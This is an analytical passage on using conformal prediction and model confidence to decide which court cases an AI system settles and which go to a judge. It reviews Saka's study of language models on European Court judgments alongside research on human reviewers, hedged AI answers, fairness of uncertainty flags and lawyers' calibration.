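1. Collect $n$ cases with known outcomes that the model didn't train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score for how far the model was from the truth, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the actual outcome.
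3. Choose $\alpha$, the share of misses to accept, and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, calculate the score that each possible outcome would have, and keep every outcome at or below the cut-off.

With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.10$, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, for example 0.62. If the model gives a new case a 0.80 probability of a violation, "violation" scores 0.20 and "no violation" scores 0.80. Only "violation" stays in the set, so the system can decide the case. If the probability is 0.55, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, both outcomes stay in the set, and the case goes to a judge.

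The guarantee is that the set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time:

$$P(\text{true outcome} \in \text{set}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it was equally likely to appear at any position among them. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked, and 90 of those places are at or below the cut-off. The argument holds even for a poor model, although a poor model will return both outcomes most of the time.

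Statisticians also call this 90% "coverage", but it differs from both the share of cases a model decides and the accuracy of those decisions. If the system keeps both outcomes for 600 of 1,000 cases and one outcome for the other 400, the 600 sets with both outcomes always include the correct one. The guarantee allows 100 misses overall, and all of them can fall among the 400 cases that the system decides, so a quarter of the automatic decisions could be wrong.

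### Two current models and a word counter

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) applied conformal prediction to current language models on the same European Court data. The system only had to say whether the Court found at least one violation, a simpler task than in the 2024 study, and it did so in 89.8% of the 1,000 test cases.

Saka gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a sample of 200 cases, half with a violation. Each model read each case's fact paragraphs, typically 20 to 25, and gave a violation probability for the whole case and a score for each paragraph. For comparison, Saka trained a conventional program on 9,000 earlier cases to score paragraphs by the words and two-word phrases in them.

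| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, whole case | 0.830 | 0.158 |
| GPT-5.5, whole case | 0.851 | 0.205 |
| Word counts, average over paragraphs | 0.837 | not reported |
| Opus 4.8, paragraph scores fused | 0.816 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5.5, paragraph scores fused | 0.783 | 0.463 |

AUROC here measures how well the scores separate cases with a violation from cases without one, which is a little different from separating right answers from wrong ones. With 200 cases the margin of error is about 0.05, so neither language model was clearly better than counting words. The models may have been trained on these judgments, but if so, it gave the models no visible advantage.

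The fused scores come from a proposal that Saka set out to test, that combining evidence paragraph by paragraph with formal rules of probability would beat a single overall judgment. One of these rules is Bayesian updating. It starts from the odds of a violation in past cases, 0.898 to 0.102 or about 8.8 to 1, and multiplies them by a factor for each paragraph. For a paragraph with score $p_i$ and a base rate of $b = 0.898$, the factor is

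$$\frac{p_i/b}{(1-p_i)/(1-b)}.$$

A paragraph raises the odds of a violation only if the model scores it above 0.898. A score of 0.70 divides the odds by almost four, even though it leans towards a violation, and a neutral 0.50 divides them by nearly nine. These factors are multiplied together across the 20 or more paragraphs in a typical case.

Saka works through a case in which national courts dismissed a man's paternity claim as out of time without weighing his reasons or the child's interests. The European Court found a violation. Opus scored the case 0.70 overall and its nine paragraphs from 0.56 to 0.97, averaging 0.79. Combining the nine paragraph scores by Bayesian updating gave a violation probability of 0.12.

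The formula and this case both suggest that the method pulls probabilities towards "no violation", rather than towards the more common outcome, which is Saka's explanation. A long case whose paragraphs mostly score below 0.898 will usually end up with a violation probability near zero. Saka reports that an undamped version gave 96% of cases a violation probability of 0.000. When half the sample are violations, a system that is nearly certain of "no violation" in almost every case will have an ECE close to 0.5, which fits the observed 0.46. A plain average of the same paragraph scores had an ECE of 0.160 for Opus and 0.125 for GPT-5.5, so the models' reading of the paragraphs didn't cause the high ECE.

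### Did fusion make the models safer?

Saka argues that the fused scores were still useful because they sent more of the system's errors to a person. With a 90% conformal guarantee, review caught about 87% of the errors the fused system would have made, compared with about 68% when the system used the models' own overall probabilities. But the fused system also decided far fewer cases automatically. The last column below shows the share of automatic decisions that were wrong.

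| Method | Cases decided | Decided wrongly, share of all cases | Decided wrongly, share of cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, whole case | 51% | 7.3% | 14% |
| Opus 4.8, fused | 22% | 4.7% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, whole case | 59% | 7.3% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, fused | 22% | 4.3% | 20% |
| Word counts, fused | 59% | 9.4% | 16% |

The fused system had a higher error rate on the cases it decided than the system that used the model's own probability. It made fewer errors in total because it decided fewer cases. In selective prediction, a stricter system should have a lower error rate, since it should keep the decisions most likely to be right.

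Using the models directly also gives poor results at the accuracy a court would want. Saka calculated what share of the 200 cases each score could decide while staying above a required accuracy. Opus's overall probability could decide 5% of the cases at 90% accuracy and 2%, or four cases, at 95%. The word-count scores could decide 58% and 42%. Saka recalibrated the scores on the same cases used for this test, which makes them look better than they would on new cases. The word-count model was also trained on 9,000 judgments from the Court, while Opus had no such training.

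### The 96.8% result

The result in Saka's abstract comes from a tuned system tested on all 1,000 cases. The system recalibrates the fused score and uses separate thresholds for "violation" and "no violation". The thresholds let it decide as many cases as possible while keeping a 95% upper limit on the error rate among decided cases under a ceiling. Saka split the cases in half 200 times, each time setting the thresholds on one half and testing them on the other.

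The last column of this table shows the share of errors that reviewers would catch if the system picked the same number of cases at random.

| System and required accuracy | Cases decided | Accuracy on decided cases | Errors caught by review | Caught by random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 95% | 29% | 85.9% | 72.1% | 71% |
| Tuned, 95% | 14% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 86% |
| Untuned, 90% | 52% | 85.4% | 51.9% | 48% |
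| Tuned, 90% | 20% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 80% |

A program that answered "violation" to every case would be right 89.8% of the time and would leave no cases to a judge. The tuned system raises accuracy to 96.8%, but only by leaving 86% of cases to a judge. The untuned system that Saka uses for comparison is less accurate than the constant answer, and it picks cases for review little better than random selection would.

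Given the scores' AUROC, 96.8% accuracy seems unremarkable. The tuned system's score achieved an AUROC of about 0.81. If the scores of cases with and without a violation followed two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC, answering "violation" for the 14% of cases with the highest scores would be wrong about 1% of the time. Real scores won't follow those curves exactly, but the tuned system's 3.2% error rate is not obviously an improvement.

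Under the cost rule, the saving is small. Out of 1,000 cases, the tuned system decides 140, four or five of them wrongly, and sends the other 860 to review. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the total cost is equivalent to about 905 reviews, compared with 1,000 for reviewing every case. If an error costs more than about 31 reviews, reviewing every case is cheaper.

The ceiling on errors also failed for the rare cases without a violation, where it mattered most. Saka designed the procedure so that the error rate would exceed the ceiling in at most 5% of splits. It did so in 1.5% of splits for cases with a violation, but in 46% for cases without one. Saka reports this failure and attributes it to the small number of cases without a violation.

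The arithmetic supports that explanation. If a system makes no errors on $n$ calibration cases, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, so a limit below 5% requires at least 59 cases. Saka reports about 75 cases without a violation in each split, but 10.2% of 500 is 51. With 51 cases and no errors, the limit is 5.7%. A larger archive would help, but only about 10% of the cases in these data have no violation, so getting 59 of them would take nearly 600 judgments. A system that makes a few errors would need many more.

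It is also doubtful that the headline result measures how well language models perform. Opus and GPT-5.5 scored only 200 of the 1,000 cases. Saka doesn't say which scores went into the tuned system for the other 800, but the word counts are the only scores the study describes for the full set. A program that counts words most likely produced the 96.8%, and no one has yet shown that a current language model's confidence can select cases for human adjudication as well on this scale.

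Saka works for JudicialMind, which sells AI agents for legal work to law firms and company legal departments. The paper concludes that vendors can defend a claim of "calibrated selective automation" better than a claim of superior prediction. Several of its findings are unfavourable to the products it discusses, including the failed ceiling and the language models' tie with word counts. But the study has one author, three language models helped design the tuned system, and the text sometimes describes the results more favourably than the tables support. For example, it states that the conformal guarantee held at every setting, but word counts reached only 78.9% against a target of 80%.

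### A guarantee for the average case

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the guarantee as holding on average over both the new case and the data used to set the cut-off. So even when the guarantee holds perfectly, the 90% figure doesn't apply to any particular applicant's case before the Court.

A 90% guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so success on many easy cases can offset failure on the hard ones. Judges divided on about 7% of the alleged violations that Xu and colleagues collected from the European Court. A system could miss the outcome of every one of those, plus another 3% of the total, and still meet the guarantee.

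A litigant would want a guarantee that holds for their own case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% for each individual case unless its predictions are too wide to be useful. A guarantee for each of several groups is possible if the analyst defines the groups beforehand and has enough cases in each. Saka's separate treatment of the two outcomes is an attempt at this. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) performs almost equally well on questions about inventions and questions about landmarks, whereas the standard method met its target only for the two combined. Those groups depend on a question's topic, which is known before anyone answers it, but an analyst can't group pending cases by whether the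 judges will split.

The average is also taken over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) objects that a hospital has only one such set and may have drawn a bad one. A formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the variation in coverage from one set to another. With 50 calibration cases and a 90% target, the true coverage of a court's system has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, and roughly one court in nine would get a system with coverage below 85%. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about one point.

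All of this assumes that new cases resemble those used for calibration. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a target of 90% for how often the prediction set contains the true answer. Four of the five met that target on patients from the same source as the calibration data. On patients from another source, the prediction set contained the true answer only 21% to 25% of the time.

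Courts rarely face a change that sudden, but their cases do change. Parliaments amend statutes, higher courts overrule lines of authority, and wars bring thousands of applications of a kind the court has hardly seen. Saka's experiment couldn't detect this problem, because it split the cases at random and both halves covered the same period. A court would have to set its thresholds on past judgments and use them on future applications. A fairer test would set the thresholds on one year's judgments and check them on the next year's.

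An unfamiliar case will sometimes get a low score and go to a judge, but not reliably. Rabanser and Papernot found that as new images moved further from the training data, the risk-coverage curve moved further from the perfect one, and the cases the model kept after abstaining were no longer the easy ones. Their examples include cancer detection on tissue slides from a different hospital. A novel legal argument may be presented in familiar wording, and a model that relies on wording will be as confident about it as about the routine cases it resembles.

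Whoever runs the model can also tamper with its confidence. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, showed that an operator can raise a model's confidence to conceal its errors, or lower it to deny people a service, while accuracy remains high. An agency that wanted to slow down one type of claim could lower the model's confidence on those claims, and a check of overall accuracy wouldn't reveal it. Rabanser proposes auditing calibration, with a technical proof that the audited model is the one in use.

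The evidence so far comes from experiments on old judgments. Saka writes for firms and courts that are considering a system that assigns cases by a model's confidence, but names no court or agency that uses one. Santosh and colleagues name none either, and they state that they do not advocate using outcome classifiers in courts.

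## What happens after an uncertain case is passed to a person?

Studies of case assignment usually count an error as caught as soon as the system sends the case to a person. Saka counts 96.3% of the tuned system's errors as caught, but no reviewer took part in the experiment. If reviewers decided 70% of those cases correctly, review would catch about 67% of the errors. Reviewers would also get some cases wrong that the model would have got right.

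If reviewers can make mistakes, the cost rule requires them to be more accurate than the model by enough to justify the cost of review. If an error costs as much as ten reviews and the model would be right on 60% of the referred cases, the reviewer has to be right on more than 70% of them. A judge's accuracy on all cases doesn't show whether she would exceed 70% on the referred ones, because those may be harder for her too.

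Comparing the model with the judge also requires a standard other than the judge's own decision. When a model predicts what a court will decide, that decision is the answer key, so the judge is correct by definition. Another outcome could serve as the standard, such as whether a higher court reversed the decision or whether a released defendant reoffended.

### Does the reviewer know more?

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reviewers who know something the model doesn't from those who have only the same information. Research going back to the 1950s has found that experts with no extra information tend to predict less accurately than statistical models, at least when new cases resemble past ones. Hullman and colleagues would expect full automation to give the best decisions in that situation, although liability may still require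 a human. This weakens the argument for referring a dispute to a judge who will see only the papers the model read, unless she can interpret them better than the model did.

A calibrated score can mislead a reviewer who has information the model lacks. Suppose a model uses court records to give each defendant in a group a 70% chance of reoffending. Half of them have just found steady work, which the records don't show. Of those, 50% will reoffend, compared with 90% of the rest. The model is perfectly calibrated for the group, but a judge who learns at the hearing that a defendant has found work should use 50%, and she would make worse decisions if she trusted the score.

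Judges may also give weight to things that predict nothing. Hullman and colleagues mention a defendant's expressions of remorse as a signal that people often assume judges can use. They add that until very recently organisations had few ways to check whether their experts' extra information was useful.

### Does the reviewer have time?

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the EU. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, 2.26 million cases were pending at the end of 2024, 82% of them in trial courts, and the judges had no support staff. Trial judges had about 600 cases each. If a system like Saka's decided 14% of them, each judge would still have just over 500.

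The largest experiment so far with judges and a language model also took place in Pakistan. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an assistant built for the country's trial courts, and training in how to use it. The second got access to AI and general training on law and technology, and the third got only the general training. Judges in the first group were more likely to adopt the tool.

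JudgeGPT combines GPT-4 with nearly 130,000 Pakistani opinions and statutes to help with research and drafting. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) quotes Mehmood as saying that the judges resolved more cases without a corresponding fall in the quality of their decisions. This is good evidence that AI can free up judges' time, which they would need to review referred cases. But the trial varied access and training, not how the tool expressed confidence, so it doesn't show whether judges would use a confidence score well. The experiments that do test this used members of the public.

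### How people use a list of possible answers

Hullman and colleagues object that a conformal prediction set lists possible answers without showing which are more likely, so each reviewer has to invent her own method of using it. They describe several such methods.

Suppose a lawyer in a court's registry must decide which of four rights a complaint concerns, and the model's 90% set contains only family life and property. She might use the set to check her own opinion, assuming a 90% chance that it contains the correct answer and dividing that 90% between the two rights in proportion to how likely she already thought each was. Or she might ignore the other two rights and treat family life and property as equally likely.

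| Right | Her view before | Set as a check | Set as the only options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair trial | 50% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Family life | 30% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Property | 10% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Free expression | 10% | 1.7% | 0% |

A very cautious lawyer might ignore the probabilities and choose the option that would do the least harm if wrong. The first method also applies the 90% to this particular set, which is a common mistake.

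People do seem to benefit from these sets in practice. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 450 paid participants, followed by tests on another 150. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, labelled the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set, which is shorter when the model is more confident. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

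| Effect on accuracy (Cohen's d) | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set compared with no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal set compared with three fixed answers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. All six differences were statistically significant. The sets didn't consistently save time.

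The model alone was still more accurate than the people it was helping on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time, while people given conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time and people given three fixed answers 55.4%. If accuracy were the same on court cases, passing them to a person would add errors.

The gains were largest where the set contained a single answer. A court that assigned cases by conformal prediction would let the system decide those cases and leave its judges only the others, where the sets helped least. People working alone also did worse on the items with larger sets, so items that were hard for the model tended to be hard for them too. When a case has only two possible outcomes, an uncertain set gives the judge no information except that the model is unsure.

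### How the wording of a warning changes reliance

Most users see a model's uncertainty expressed in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the workers also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For two of the groups, the researchers began a random half of the answers with a hedge, so the hedges did not indicate whether an answer was right.

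| What participants saw | Agreed with the engine | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Participants without the AI never saw its answers but reached the same ones 58.4% of the time. The first-person hedge reduced agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9, both statistically significant. The impersonal hedge had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

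Since the hedges were random, they didn't help by showing people which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%). More likely, a few hedges made people more careful about every answer, which helps when the engine is wrong half the time. With an engine that was right nine times in ten, the same caution could easily do more harm than good.

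Hedging some answers may also make people trust the unhedged ones more. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% when the engine never hedged. Kim and colleagues didn't test that difference, and it may be noise, but it could also mean that readers took the absence of a warning as reassurance. A judge who sees flags on some cases might likewise trust the unflagged ones more.

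*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer under dozens of different phrasings. They relied on it 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". No phrase fell between 16% and 52%. "I'm pretty sure it's" got 52%, less than the plain "I would answer it's" at 68%. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. Overall, people treat such phrases almost like an on/off switch for relying on the answer, so a model would have trouble conveying 70% confidence in words.

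### Who gets the uncertain decision?

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines whose cases a system would treat as uncertain. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants are women, and a model is uncertain about 20% of the men and 40% of the women. It would flag 160 men and 80 women, so women would be a third of the flagged cases but only a fifth of the defendants.

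Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling an uncertain case when a human makes every decision. The system can withhold its prediction, so that the human decides unaided, or show it with a yellow flag. They define uncertainty by entropy, measured in bits so that its maximum is 1. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the system would withhold or flag a prediction when the model's probability was between about 0.32 and 0.68.

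In their deliberately simple sentencing example, a model predicts whether an offender has a high or low risk of reoffending, and the judge gives a strict sentence to those she considers high risk and a light one to the others. If the system shows an uncertain prediction and flags it, there are four possibilities.

| Scenario | Model's uncertain prediction | Judge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High risk | Agrees | Strict |
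| 2 | Low risk | Overrides | Strict |
| 3 | Low risk | Agrees | Light |
| 4 | High risk | Overrides | Light |

In scenario 1, the judge may have deferred to the model despite the flag, and if the model is unreliable for the offender's group, its error carries over into the sentence. Scenario 2 worries Sargeant and colleagues most. The judge may have information the model lacks, or the flag may have given her a reason to act on a stereotype when the model's prediction, though uncertain, would have been more lenient.

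In Scenario 4, a judge notices that the model has misjudged someone unusual, which is what defenders of human review hope for. Sargeant and colleagues think the evidence for it is weak. They cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which most overrides of an algorithm either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. A small minority of decision-makers did beat the algorithm, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance. Sargeant and colleagues describe these as lenders' overrides, but Angelova and colleagues studied American judges deciding on bail, so the result is more relevant to sentencing than a study of lenders would be.

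If the system withholds the prediction instead, judges sentence the flagged women in the example above without the model but sentence most other offenders with it. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this is harder to defend under the UK's Equality Act 2010. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and a court would ask whether a milder measure was available. They consider recalibrating the model, setting thresholds by group and showing a flag milder because none of these puts people through a separate process. They conclude that the flag is legally preferable but that its effect on the quality of decisions is unknown, since they did a legal analysis and ran no experiment.

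The experiment by Kim and colleagues is a rough test of that missing part, and it shows no advantage for the flag. Their engine was right half the time, about as expected for a model's most uncertain yes-or-no predictions. People who never saw its answers did at least as well (74.2%) as people who saw them with first-person hedges (72.8%). Nearly all of those without the AI searched the internet themselves, while only about a quarter of the hedged group reported doing so. Withholding a near-random prediction loses little information and may lead the reviewer to research the question herself.

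Judges may also be unable to discount a number once they have seen it. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring, the pull of a figure already seen, influenced their decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing provided it came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues see these warnings as an early version of the yellow flag and doubt that they make judges more sceptical, because judges have little means of evaluating the tool.

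If a court let a model decide the cases it was confident about, the gap between the tracks would widen. Only people whose cases were flagged would get a judge, so being flagged might be an advantage. Sargeant and colleagues report that the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits most fully automated decisions, with safeguards that include a right to contest them. The safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, so an agency has a reason to add a reviewer who agrees with nearly everything. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that systems record the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered a flag, and the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing.

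### Do lawyers and judges know when they are right?

A model's calibration should be compared with that of the people it might replace. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked litigators in 44 American states to pick a case heading for trial, name the minimum result they would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving it. The 481 lawyers the researchers could follow up with after their cases ended had an average confidence of 64%, and about 57% met their goal.

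| Lawyer acted for | Average confidence | Met the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendant | 50% | 44% |

Larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the averages. The 65 lawyers who gave themselves at most a 45% chance of success averaged 27% confidence, but 48% succeeded. Those with 46% to 65% confidence were well calibrated, and those with more were overconfident. According to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, lawyers who were 86% to 100% sure succeeded only 70% of the time.

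These figures imply an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.13. The least confident group underestimated its chances by about 21 points, so the other 416 lawyers must have overestimated theirs by about 12 points on average to produce the overall gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar ECE, 0.158, on Saka's sample of European Court cases. The comparison is loose, because the lawyers chose their own goals and could influence the result, while the model read the facts of finished cases. The study also lost 331 of its original 859 lawyers because their trials were postponed, and slow cases may be harder to predict.

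More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated. Those with more than ten years in practice had an average confidence of 63% and a success rate of 55%, compared with 65% and 57% for the others. An earlier Dutch study, however, found that specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also asked some of the lawyers in their study to list reasons why they might fail before giving a number, a technique that had worked with general-knowledge questions. Average confidence was 64.3% with or without the list.

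One reason lawyers don't learn from experience may be that they misremember their goals. When the researchers called back, 66% of the lawyers claimed to have met their minimum goal, about 9 percentage points more than actually had. Two-thirds of those who had missed it were pleased with the result.

None of this evidence measures judges' calibration. Judges don't take a side, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite research in which experts' forecasts depended on whom they were working for, so judges may be less overconfident than litigators. But they get even less feedback, because most judgments are never appealed and appeal courts can be wrong too. The anchoring study and the bail study show that judges make predictable errors, but neither compares how confident judges were with how often they were right.

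The lawyers' poor calibration is a reason not to reject a model merely because its confidence is imperfect. The model should be compared with the person who would otherwise decide the same cases. Their record is also a reason not to side automatically with whichever is more confident when the model and a reviewer disagree. A reviewer calibrated like these litigators is right about 70% of the time when she is 90% confident, so a model with a well-calibrated confidence of 75% is the better guide, unless she has information the model lacks.

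It is still reasonable to hold a model to a higher standard than a lawyer, because its overconfidence affects every case it handles, while a lawyer's affects her own clients. A model's overconfidence is also far easier to correct. Fitting a single parameter to a few hundred decided cases can bring its average confidence into line with its accuracy, while neither years of practice nor listing reasons did that for the lawyers.
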